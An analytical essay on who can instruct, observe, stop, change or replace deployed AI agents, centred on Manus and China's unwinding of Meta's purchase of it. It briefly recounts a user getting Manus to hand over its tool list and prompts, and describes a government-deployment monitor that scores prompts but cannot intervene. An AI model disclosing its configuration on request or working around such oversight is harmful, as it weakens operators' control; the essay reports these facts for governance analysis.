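# Who Controls a Deployed AI Agent: Small Developers, the Chinese State and State Computers

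## Who can direct, stop or change an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file store or a program that runs code. While a chatbot might answer a question about flights, an agent can open the airline's site, fill in the form and pay. Releases of such products surged in late 2024 and 2025. One that drew early attention was Manus, which a small company called Butterfly Effect built on models that other companies had trained.

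In *The political economy of Manus AI*, a March 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that Chinese computer owners would face the same problems with Chinese agents as American owners. The most important of those Chinese owners, he wrote, are the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), its affiliates and the military, and he predicted that Manus "will roam CCP computers too". He thought Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, and its few dozen employees would be in charge "in the short run, yes, more or less". He was less sure about the long run, because he expected the company's staff to rely increasingly on agents from other makers, and he imagined a system of checks and balances developing among the agents. He doubted that the CCP could steer every aspect of what Manus does, but he expected it to have access in principle to the data the company collects.

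Cowen was speculating from early reports, and whether he was right depends on what counts as being "in charge" of an agent. A company that writes an agent's instructions can still lose access to the underlying model overnight, and a government may not know why an agent running on its own computer refused a request. It helps to first look at the parts of an agent separately.

### The parts of an agent

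An AI agent is built around a model, which exists as weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A host is whoever runs the computers that execute the model or the harness, and the two often have different hosts. The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into a mailbox or a database. Updates replace the weights or the harness from time to time, and logs record what the agent did.

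One company rarely holds all of these. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) describes two arrangements at the carmaker Volvo, which uses agents to test the screen interfaces in cars. In one, Volvo maintains everything around the model, from the control loop down to the device. In the other, outside vendors maintain the control loop and the handling of context, while Volvo keeps the instruction template and the tools. Swapping the model can change the agent's behaviour even if the harness stays the same. The new model may break a request into different steps, mark the job finished earlier or later, or repeat an action the old model performed once.

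Logs are also split between the model's vendor and the agent's owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace an unknown agent to its owner, assumes a setup it considers typical, in which the vendor hosts the model and logs the requests to it, while the harness and tools run on the owner's machines, where the vendor can't see them. The vendor therefore knows which account sent a request but not what the agent did with the answer.

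*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey of who controls which parts of an agent, documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all of them ran on closed models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google (Gemini). Outside those three companies, only Chinese developers ran proprietary models of their own. Developers had published the harness for seven of the agents, and the other 23 were fully closed. The survey relied on public documents and some correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so its counts show what companies say they offer.

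### Six powers

Control over an agent means the power to instruct, observe, stop, change or replace it, or to compel someone else who can do one of these things.

An employee who tells an agent to book the nine o'clock train is instructing it. The developer also instructs it, through standing text the employee can't see, which tells it never to pay without asking. A vendor that reads logs of the agent's requests is observing it.

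Users can halt a single task in some agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four agents that run autonomously. Some business platforms offer only a switch that stops all agents at once. A model provider (the company that trained the model) can stop every agent that depends on its model, including agents built by other firms. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off access to its Claude models for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

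Changing an agent means altering its weights, harness or permissions, and for a rented model the provider holds most of this power. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of six providers, found no contract that promised to keep a given model the same or to announce changes. Every contract let the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic commits to 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but it does so in its documentation, which it can rewrite, and not in its commercial terms. Four of the six providers offer "pinned" names for versions that are meant to stay fixed, but these don't rule out all change. OpenAI states that it alters its server configuration a few times a year and that this can shift the same model's output. The customer may never notice a change, because tests of behaviour catch a substituted model only if it behaves differently on those tests (*Governable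 Individuals*, 2026).

Replacing an AI agent means substituting a different model or agent. The US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in 2026 and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let users choose among model providers, which makes replacing the model easy. For users of the other agents, replacement involves something like Volvo's retuning work.

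The power to compel depends on what the compelled party can do. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building search agents that don't depend on outside providers, reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers after a US government directive restricted access by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restriction. In this episode the government had no way to suspend the models itself, and it didn't need one because Anthropic could. An order to a company therefore has no effect if the company can't reach the copy of the model that the government is targeting.

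### Legal authority and practical ability

Each of the six powers can exist in law, in practice, or in both. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty in the same way for countries. Legal sovereignty is a matter of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, while operational sovereignty is the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act. Cruzes, a network engineer, writes about data centres, power supply and optical cables, and is mainly concerned that a state may legally own AI assets but lack the electricity to run them. The distinction also applies fairly well to a single agent. For example, a contract may forbid a use that the company cannot prevent, and a technician may have the password to a system that he has no right to access.

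An agent can have valid credentials without having legal authority to act. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical authorisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can't establish under what legal authority the agent acted, whether anyone validly granted that authority, or who is responsible for the result. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry to fill this gap, so they have an interest in showing that it is large. A valid key held by an agent inside a ministry's network proves little more than that somebody gave the agent access.

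### Four forms of deployment

Who holds which power by default depends mostly on where the weights and the harness run.

In the simplest case, the developer runs the agent as a service on its own cloud. OpenAI trained the model inside its ChatGPT Agent, wrote the harness, and runs the virtual computer on which the agent acts. The user can instruct the agent, interrupt it, or switch to another provider, but OpenAI controls nearly everything else.

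Manus is a different kind of agent, which its developer built on a rented model. HubSpot, a maker of business software, also rents the models for its Breeze agents, which run only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot controls the orchestration, its customers configure the agents, and OpenAI can change the underlying models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists what a customer using a model provider's interface doesn't control: which version a model name points to, which submodel a router picks for each request, which safety filters apply, and when the provider shuts the model down. At least two companies can therefore stop or change an agent built on a rented model, and none of them sees the whole system.

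With an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download), a user can run a copy on their own hardware. The maker receives no logs from that copy and cannot shut it down. The user, or whoever runs the machines for them, takes over all the practical powers and the work that goes with them. The maker's training choices remain in the weights, though, and the user may not know what they were. *Project Greenhouse* cautions that having the weights may still not give an organisation the control it wants, partly because it is hard to check whether a model's behaviour fits the organisation's values.

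A company's closed model inside a government network is an unusual case because the weights remain the company's secret but run where the company can't access them. The best evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The department had based its risk assessment on Anthropic having backdoor access to its deployed models. It later backed away from this claim, and the court treated it as undisputed that no such access exists. Anthropic's usage policy for the department is "a purely contractual limit", which the company can't enforce technically, and it can't directly see how the department uses the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block an activity as it happens. The government version has a monitor that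 scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes the government's side, arguing that the vendor of a closed model keeps unilateral authority to modify or withdraw the service, and that this is a supply-chain risk regardless of its current usage policy. This is plainly true of a model on the vendor's own cloud. For a copy on a classified network, the court record is evidence against this, at least until the customer wants a newer version, which the vendor can decline to supply. Anthropic told an appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

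| Power | Service on the developer's cloud | Agent on a rented model | Open-weight copy on the user's hardware | Closed model in a government network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | User, within the developer's rules | User and developer, within the model provider's rules | User | Government, within a contract and the model's trained limits |
| Observe | Developer | Model provider sees requests to the model; developer sees the harness | User | Government and its host |
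| Stop | User for one task; developer for everyone | User for one task; developer, model provider or host for everyone | User | Government and its host |
| Change | Developer | Model provider (weights); developer (harness) | User, given the skill and hardware | Company makes new versions; government controls the tools and permissions |
| Replace | User, by leaving | Developer (model); user (whole agent) | User | Government |
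| Compel | States with a hold on the developer | States with a hold on the developer, model provider or host | States with a hold on the user | The same government, over the company and the host |

These are defaults, and a contract or a statute can move any of them.

### Who should have the last word

Several recent papers discuss which party should have final authority over an AI agent, and they start from the fairly common view that these powers are scattered. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) traces the chain from a model's developer through one or more deployers to the user and concludes that nobody controls all of it. The European Union's AI Act reflects this by dividing duties among the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such divisions can be dangerous, because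 software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, who then have the responsibility without the practical control.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, considers two positions. The first gives privileged authority to the provider of the most capable models, because it sees dangerous capabilities first, and the second lets the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences decide. Wang supports the second with routine examples, such as an agent about to change a setting on a payment system. The provider sees the command, but only the company using the agent knows whether the system is critical, whether the change can be rolled back and who has to approve it. Wang concedes the strongest objection, that no ordinary business can detect a jump in, for example, a model's usefulness for biological weapons. Wang therefore concludes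 that providers should decide whether to release a model and with what capabilities, and that deployers should decide on concrete actions.

That seems right for a bank or a hospital, but it fits Cowen's case less well. Wang compares frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, but not China. The layers also depend on the provider and the deployer being independent of each other. If a state deploys the agent and can also give orders to the company that trained the model, that state may control both layers.

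Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, look at the opposite danger, a state that depends on its supplier. They say a military keeps "decision sovereignty" if it controls six things: which outputs may inform which operations, how tasks are routed among models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what the logs record, and who approves the final action. A supplier can weaken this control without giving orders. It can build restrictions into the model, update it, threaten to withdraw it, or leave the customer unable to reconstruct why an output never appeared. They propose treating models as interchangeable parts of a structure that the state owns. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but it offers a usable way to assess dependence, which is to ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

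The question helps because the table above doesn't show which party matters most when three companies can each stop an agent. The power to stop an agent generally matters more when the other side would struggle to replace what it loses. A customer with a second model ready may lose an afternoon when a provider cuts it off, while a customer without one loses the agent.

Wei and Shu also describe a slower kind of dependence that none of the six powers covers. Operators and procurement staff may gradually adjust their expectations to what the dominant model offers. This is close to Cowen's harder question of how far the Party's decisions might come to derive from what Manus and other systems advise, interpret and collect. Officials could hold every power in the table and still approve nearly everything an agent drafts for them. To find out whether that is happening, one would need to know how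 often they reject or rewrite the drafts, which a list of who can switch the agent off doesn't show.

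## Manus: a small company's agent built on other companies' models

Butterfly Effect released Manus as an invitation-only preview on 6 March 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company said the agent could screen CVs, plan trips and analyse stocks from basic instructions, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, called it "truly autonomous". Resellers were soon asking 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) or more for an invitation code.

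### Butterfly Effect before the launch

Xiao Hong started the company in 2022, after building and selling a tool for business accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Its first product, Monica, was a browser extension that let users reach several companies' chatbots in one place. ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025), a profile that draws on Xiao's Chinese interviews, quotes his reasons for not training a large model himself. He thought training one made no sense without a much bigger business, and he expected cloud companies to supply customised models to firms like his. In 2023 he saw that Poe, which he described as essentially "a shell around a big model", was growing faster than any product except ChatGPT. He told investors that perfecting the shell would still be a big deal.

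Ji, who had made a web browser as a teenager, joined Xiao in late 2022, and Zhang Tao joined later to run the product. The venture fund ZhenFund backed the company first, followed by Tencent and Sequoia Capital China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered about $30 million for the company in early 2024. Xiao refused, and a funding round at the end of that year valued it at nearly $100 million. Cowen's figure of a "few dozen employees" was probably a little low, since about 120 people worked for the company in China by mid-2025. The company was still far smaller than the firms whose models it used.

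Xiao aimed at customers outside China, and Monica's website didn't mention that the company was Chinese. Monica's extension asked for permission to log keystrokes, and Xiao openly called the private data it gathered one of the key assets the company needed to grow. So Butterfly Effect had a commercial reason to observe its users before it had an agent that could do so.

### The borrowed parts

The company did not name its models at the launch. A user on X called Jian found out by asking Manus for the code in its virtual computer, which Manus provided. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that he found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools, and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. Ji confirmed the basic design. He added that the code Jian obtained was only lightly obfuscated and did nothing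 except receive commands from the agents.

According to TechNode (2025), Ji also said that Manus used several fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower kind of work. *Manus AI & Qwen*, a page on the unofficial website qwen-ai.pages.dev, attributes a fuller explanation to him: when the team began, the only Claude model available was the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it needed many auxiliary models around it. If the quotation is genuine, Butterfly Effect trained its Qwen versions partly to make up for Claude's weaknesses.

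The virtual computers also came from a supplier, E2B. Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* gives E2B's own account, and E2B has an interest in making its product look necessary. Butterfly Effect first tried Docker, a common way of packaging software, but each environment took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the functions of a full operating system. An E2B machine started in about 150 milliseconds. The team had it working in half a day, whereas building the equivalent would have taken a dedicated group of engineers months. Manus ran E2B's software on its own machines.

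Of these suppliers, only Anthropic could remotely shut off what it provided. Butterfly Effect had copies of the Qwen weights, Browser Use and E2B's software, so in practice it could have kept running them if their makers objected, though it would have lost updates and support.

### One task, from request to result

Suppose a recruiter uploads a folder of 50 CVs and asks Manus to rank the candidates for an engineering job. Tizkova's case study and the details Ji confirmed describe how the 2025 version worked. A January 2026 Manus post about its virtual computers, which it calls sandboxes, explains how the company stored files by then.

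The recruiter's files go into a sandbox, a cloud virtual machine that Manus creates for this one task and isolates from other users' tasks. The recruiter can inspect the files there. Butterfly Effect runs the system, so it can refuse the upload or close the account, and it could read or alter the files. It promises not to read or share user data without authorisation, but the promise doesn't technically prevent it from doing so. The 50 applicants have no control over any of this and probably don't know it is happening.

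Next, a planner agent splits the request into subtasks, such as extracting the text, choosing criteria, scoring each candidate and writing a table. The planner is a language model, and the harness sends it the recruiter's sentence along with instructions that Butterfly Effect wrote. When that model is Claude, the request leaves Butterfly Effect's system and goes to Anthropic or to a cloud company that resells Claude. Anthropic can see the request and suspend the account that sent it. Anthropic's training of Claude also affects the answer. For example, Claude may decline to rank people by age. If the recruiter hasn't said what "best candidate" means, Butterfly Effect's instructions and the model's training determine how the planner interprets it.

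Executor agents then carry out the plan in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, such as one to open the third file, the harness passes the command to the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. The model needs the text of the CVs to score them, so the model provider receives that text piece by piece, although it never has access to the folder. If the provider served a slightly different version of the model that gave more weight to a famous university, the recruiter would see only a different order of names.

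Alibaba can stop the steps that use a fine-tuned Qwen only if Butterfly Effect runs the model on Alibaba's cloud.

Manus may also try to check a candidate's dates of employment on a networking site, which may require a password or a test that the visitor is human. The sandbox can pause while the recruiter decides whether to supply the password, refuse, or tell the agent to skip the check. The site's owner can block the agent whatever the recruiter decides. Any password or access token the recruiter uploads may stay in the sandbox with the files.

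Finally, Manus writes the ranking as a file that the recruiter can open, correct or throw away. Under the 2026 rules, the company may recycle an inactive sandbox after 7 days for free users and 21 days for Pro subscribers. It restores uploaded attachments and finished files if the user comes back later, so copies of these files, including the CVs, must remain elsewhere after the company deletes the sandbox's virtual machine.

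In principle the recruiter can watch and intervene throughout, but now has less time to do so. According to Manus, the average task took 15 minutes in April 2025 and just under four minutes that October.

A government could affect this task without access to the sandbox. Washington could act through Anthropic, as it did in June 2026, and that could stop or degrade Manus. Beijing could act through Butterfly Effect's founders and staff, who were then in China. The company held all the CVs, instructions and results, so a demand to it could yield far more than a demand to any of its suppliers. This supports Cowen's view that the Party could in principle access the data, although he gave no example of it doing so.

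### How far Butterfly Effect was in charge

Cowen's short-run answer, that the company was in charge "more or less", holds up fairly well, because no other party could control and observe nearly as much of the agent's work. Butterfly Effect wrote the standing instructions, chose the tools, decided which model handled which step, and could stop any task or the whole service. It also saw both the requests to the models and what happened in the sandbox.

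The important exception is that Anthropic could withdraw or change Claude. This was a realistic threat for a Chinese company, since Anthropic later cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Even without a cut-off, the team would have had to retune its harness each time Anthropic retired a version of Claude.

How much power this gave Anthropic depends on how well Manus could have worked without it. Five days after the launch, Zhang announced a partnership with the Qwen team that aimed to run every function of Manus on Chinese models and computing platforms (Gu and Goh, 2025, *China’s Manus AI announces partnership with Alibaba’s Qwen team*). Alibaba confirmed the collaboration. Manus therefore had a fallback in mind and was already using some of the models for it. But the company had built its agent around Claude, presumably because Claude did the main job better, so a forced switch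 in March 2025 would probably have left customers with a worse agent for a while.

Moving entirely to Chinese computing platforms would also have replaced one outside power with another, because the Chinese state can give orders to the companies that run them. Butterfly Effect shelved the Chinese version in mid-2025 when it moved to Singapore, so this arrangement never got a real test.

### The "wrapper" objection

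Cowen began from early reports that Manus was "ahead of its American counterparts". Many readers thought the discovery that Manus ran on Claude refuted that premise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #107*, his weekly newsletter on AI, that Manus wasn't entirely hype but that there was very little in "that Claude wrapper" (a wrapper is a product that mostly passes requests to someone else's model). He also replied to Cowen directly, and a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted him as calling Cowen's sentence "a rather silly way of summarizing the situation". Another commenter stopped reading Cowen's post after a few statements because they knew Manus was a wrapper around those same American counterparts.

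People who had used Manus disagreed about how good it was. The company claimed that Manus beat OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a set of test questions for general assistants. ChinaTalk reported that users found it better at basic tasks, such as rebooking flights, than the agents OpenAI and Anthropic had released. The policy researcher Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters* that many accounts on social media agreed with the company's claims, with notable exceptions. TechCrunch's *Manus probably isn't China's second 'DeepSeek moment'* (2025) doubted that the hype was justified, but reported that Hugging Face's head of product called Manus the most impressive AI tool he had tried. Most of this evidence is impressions from a preview with few users, and the only benchmark result came from the company.

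Both camps could be right, because they were judging different parts of Manus. It may well have been evidence that a small Chinese team could, at least for a few weeks, get more out of an American model than the model's maker had in its own product, but it was no evidence that China led in models.

Butterfly Effect used its wrapper to decide which files the model could open, when to ask the user and what to keep afterwards. Thin software can control these things as firmly as elaborate software can, so "wrapper" is a misleading insult when the question is who is in charge. But a thin wrapper does make it easier for customers to leave for a rival that builds something similar. Within days of the launch, Jian had obtained the list of tools and the prompts, and anybody could read them.

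The objection strengthens one part of Cowen's larger argument and weakens another. He expected much of the "cognitive capital" in his new order to come from outside the Party, and he described Chinese systems as having only crude loyalty training added after the fact. An official who took advice from the March 2025 version of Manus would often have been taking it from Claude, which had no Chinese loyalty training, so the worry about the Party's authority becomes stronger. But his prediction that Manus would run on the Party's own computers looks weaker, because ChinaTalk noted that relying on Claude would make it illegal for Manus to operate in China.

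### From a cloud sandbox to an agent with a wallet

At launch, Manus worked only in the cloud and could not go through the files on a user's computer. Cowen expected it to be able to within about a year, if it couldn't already. On 16 March 2026, almost exactly a year after his prediction, the company released a desktop application. Manus' *Introducing My Computer* presents it as the end of the agent's cloud-only design. The user adds a folder and types an instruction, and the agent runs commands on the user's machine. According to Punto Informatico's *Manus My Computer è l'agente AI che non accede al cloud*, the user either approves each command or chooses "always allow", which gives up the chance to refuse individual commands.

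Manus 2.0 followed on 28 September 2026, after Meta had agreed to buy the company and the Chinese government had forced the two apart. It runs on Cascade, a new version of the company's harness. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026) relays the company's claim that in one tested setup Cascade finished tasks in 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run. If the model was the same before and after, which the announcement doesn't state, that is a large gain from the harness alone.

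The company still rents models, now from more suppliers, but the announcement of Manus 2.0 doesn't name the default language models, so customers who use the default settings can't tell from it which company's model processes their documents. A later post in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, says only that Manus picks the best language model for each part of a task. Manus does name some of its image and video models. It uses ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 for video, and the list of posts by Manus (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro for slides. An American or a Chinese supplier could therefore take away part of the product.

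Manus Flex, an option released a day after Manus 2.0, lets customers connect their own account with a supported model provider. The provider bills them directly, while Manus supplies the planning, tools and sandbox. These customers can replace the model themselves, and if a provider stopped serving Butterfly Effect, they would not automatically lose their own accounts. Butterfly Effect still chooses which providers to support and runs the harness.

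Cue, a separate app that came out with Manus 2.0, goes further in the other direction, towards agents that act on their own. Each agent has an email address, a phone number, a wallet and a computer. It can send messages, take the user's calls and make payments within a budget the user sets. Several agents can share a group chat and pass work to one another. In the company's example, one agent researches venues for a product launch, another makes a shortlist and a third drafts the presentation. The user sets the direction and makes the final decision.

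The user's power to instruct is clear enough here, but the power to observe weakens when three agents settle details among themselves. More outsiders can also interfere. A phone company can presumably cut off the agent's number, and a payment firm can freeze its wallet, without access to the model or the harness. The budget protects the user only as long as Butterfly Effect's software enforces it. A person who answers a call from one of these agents may have no way to learn whose agent it is.

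Manus 2.0 can also start work without a new request. An email, a calendar event or a Slack message can set off a task that the user described earlier. The agent can run on a virtual machine that, according to Manus' *What is the Cloud Computer?*, is permanent and stays on around the clock. If a recruiter tells Manus to process every CV that arrives by email, any applicant can start a task by sending one, even while the recruiter is asleep.

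There is also now some evidence about Cowen's long-run doubt, which was that Butterfly Effect's employees would come to depend on agents themselves. In an October 2026 post in Releasebot's collection, the company says its product managers use Manus to collect and prioritise feedback and its team leaders use it to assign work. Staff joke that they sometimes can't tell whether they are talking to a colleague or to Manus in Slack. The post advertises a plan for business customers, so the company has good reason to exaggerate, and it doesn't report how often people overrule the agent. But if the description is accurate, models from other firms now have a part in setting priorities and assigning work, which is how managers run a company.

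The company also has far more money than the one Cowen described. In October, Boursorama (2026) carried an AFP report that the company had raised over $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) also taking part.

The company has also returned to the idea of a Chinese version. Manus 2.0 is for users overseas, but the state-run Global Times (2026) reported that the company announced on the same day that it was assembling a team for the domestic market and that its work with Chinese model developers was progressing steadily. It was advertising 11 positions, including product designers and engineers, and was still hiring at the end of September 2026. A Manus built on Chinese models would remove the legal obstacle that Claude created, and it is probably the only kind that a Party office could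 openly use.

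## How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

In early 2025, several local governments in China offered to invest in Butterfly Effect. The founders declined because they feared that ties to a Chinese government would bring scrutiny in Western markets and complicate a business aimed at customers abroad. That April, they instead raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a US venture capital firm. The round reportedly valued the company at about $500 million, and a Benchmark partner joined the board.

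By May the US Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment. The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, in force since January 2025, requires American investors to notify it when they invest in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", which include China. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the programme didn't cover the investment, because Butterfly Effect was a Cayman Islands company and didn't train its own foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude). Their argument relied partly on the "wrapper" design that critics had mocked in March.

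### The move to Singapore

In July 2025 the company shut its offices in China and moved its operations to Singapore. It didn't ask the Chinese authorities for approval, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. About 40 of some 120 employees in China moved, most of them core technical staff, and the company laid off the rest. It also closed its Chinese social media accounts and blocked access to Manus from mainland China. The US Treasury's review largely faded as a concern.

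The company kept some ties to China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an essay by a Chinese disputes lawyer, dates the Singapore company to around 2023, so the 2025 move brought people and a head office to an existing legal entity. The original Beijing company, whose engineers had developed the early version of Manus, stayed registered in China, and Xiao Hong still held 28% of it in early 2025.

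By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Its computers were also at least partly American. That month Amazon announced in *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025) that Manus had chosen its cloud service and had been using it since the launch.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The parties never disclosed a price, but press estimates started at $2 billion. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus (Associated Press, in Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025). That presumably meant buying out Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, which had all invested before Benchmark did.

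### From a review to an order

On 8 January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry answered a South China Morning Post reporter who had asked whether it was reviewing the deal, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The spokesperson, He Yadong, said the government supported mutually beneficial business abroad, but that companies had to obey Chinese law when they invested overseas, exported technology, moved data across borders or took part in cross-border acquisitions. China Daily's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that it would investigate whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. China's economic planning body, the NDRC, also looked at the deal, as did the antitrust regulator.

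In March the authorities summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and later barred them from leaving the country, according to five people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters. The Wall Street Journal instead reported that officials had advised the two men not to leave for the time being, which Chambers stresses is guidance and not a formal exit ban. No ministry has confirmed either version. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported on 26 March that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson claimed not to know of any ban, and the Commerce Ministry gave a similar answer a week later. The legal difference may not have mattered much to Xiao and Ji, since it would have been unwise to ignore the advice.

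Meanwhile, Manus staff moved into Meta's offices in Singapore and continued their projects despite the restrictions on the two founders. The company released its desktop application in mid-March.

The order came on 27 April. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports in one sentence that the office for reviewing the security of foreign investment had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The office gave no reasons and didn't name Meta. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". Xiao and Ji didn't respond to Reuters.

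A day later, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about both the order and the exit bans. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, said only that the government reviews foreign investment in accordance with the law, and did not explain the bans (quoted in Global Times, *Manus to return as independent company as separation from Meta proceeds* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, tried to reassure other founders with an article whose title, in English translation, begins *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* and goes on to mention "companies going abroad".

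The law firm Morgan Lewis calls this the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal (*The Manus Decision* (2026)). China acted after the purchase had closed in December and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O'Melveny.

### The legal route to a company in Singapore

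China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment took effect in January 2021. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly lead the review system, and an office inside the NDRC runs it day to day. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the procedure from the point of view of a Beijing lawyer who advises on such deals.

A foreign investor must file for review before it invests in a military business, or before it gains actual control of a business in a listed sector that matters to national security. The list includes important information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Owning more than half the shares counts as control, as does a smaller stake with material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The office then has 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which it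 can extend. It can clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the investment has already happened, the office can order the parties to reverse it.

Meta bought the whole company, so it clearly gained control, and an AI agent sold over the internet fits the listed sectors well enough. The difficulty is that an American company bought a Singaporean one, and China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment activity *within China*. However, the law includes activity that a foreign investor carries out "directly or indirectly".

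Chambers gives the most careful account of how the office may have got around this. Engineers in Beijing developed the early Manus. The product, the technology and the core team then moved abroad largely intact, and Meta's purchase would have put all of it under American control. On this view, Meta invested indirectly in a Chinese project, even if the company was registered in Singapore. The essay cites the order's wording, which it translates as "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project", as a sign that the office was considering more than the shares of one company.

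That is a lot to infer from the word "project". In Xinhua's English version, the "project" is the acquisition, and the phrase might just be an official's way of referring to a file. The essay's author admits that the order doesn't identify the assets, people and data it covers, or the exact legal link between Beijing and Singapore. It's also hard to say when a product would stop being Chinese under this argument, if it still counts as Chinese after its head office, servers and customers are all elsewhere.

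Nobody can take these questions to court, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes a security review decision final. The parties can only make their case before the decision, by consulting the office, answering its questions, changing the deal or accepting conditions. The essay's author suspects that the order followed a failed negotiation of this kind. The March summons is consistent with this, but neither side has described what they discussed.

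The other laws that the Commerce Ministry mentioned in January remain possibilities, but no authority has publicly applied them. Zhou thinks concerns about technology exports and Chinese data probably contributed to the decision. For technology, he points to Manus's "multi-model orchestration", the harness that divides work among rented models. This harness looked too thin to worry about in the American legal argument, though on Zhou's account it is a strategic Chinese asset. But the closest entry in China's export-control list covers AI interaction interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, and Butterfly Effect designed Manus for foreigners. The data argument looks even weaker, because Manus had blocked users in mainland China and stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

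Zhou's remaining explanation is that Beijing didn't want a leading Chinese AI company to strengthen an American rival. This is probably closest to the truth, and it doesn't depend on these technicalities.

Having a legal ground for the order didn't by itself give China a way to enforce it. On the day of the order, Reuters observed that it wasn't clear how China would annul a deal involving a company in Singapore. The penalties that Zhou lists for ignoring a decision include marks against a company's credit record, which would hardly deter Meta. Beijing's hold over Xiao and Ji gave it more leverage. Meta had paid largely for the team, and it couldn't easily run Manus with the chief executive and chief scientist stuck in another country. This explains why Meta gave in better than the statute does, though none of the parties has confirmed it.

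### How the companies separated

Meta did unwind the deal, although a person briefed on the thinking behind the order had told the Financial Times that "it's hard to unwind a done deal" (quoted in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The person said the order was more a warning against similar deals and a way to build leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. It may have served those purposes too.

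From the beginning of June, Manus and its staff were barred from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta also told its own employees to phase out Manus, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026), while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. In July, Reuters reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (cited in The Indian Express' *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*).

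Manus was a Singaporean company, but Singapore didn't contest China's intervention. According to Caixin's summary on 7 July, Singapore's position was that the affair had broken no local law and that Singapore respected other countries' security concerns. This settled the question of jurisdiction in practice, although Singapore could have made the separation slower and more awkward by objecting.

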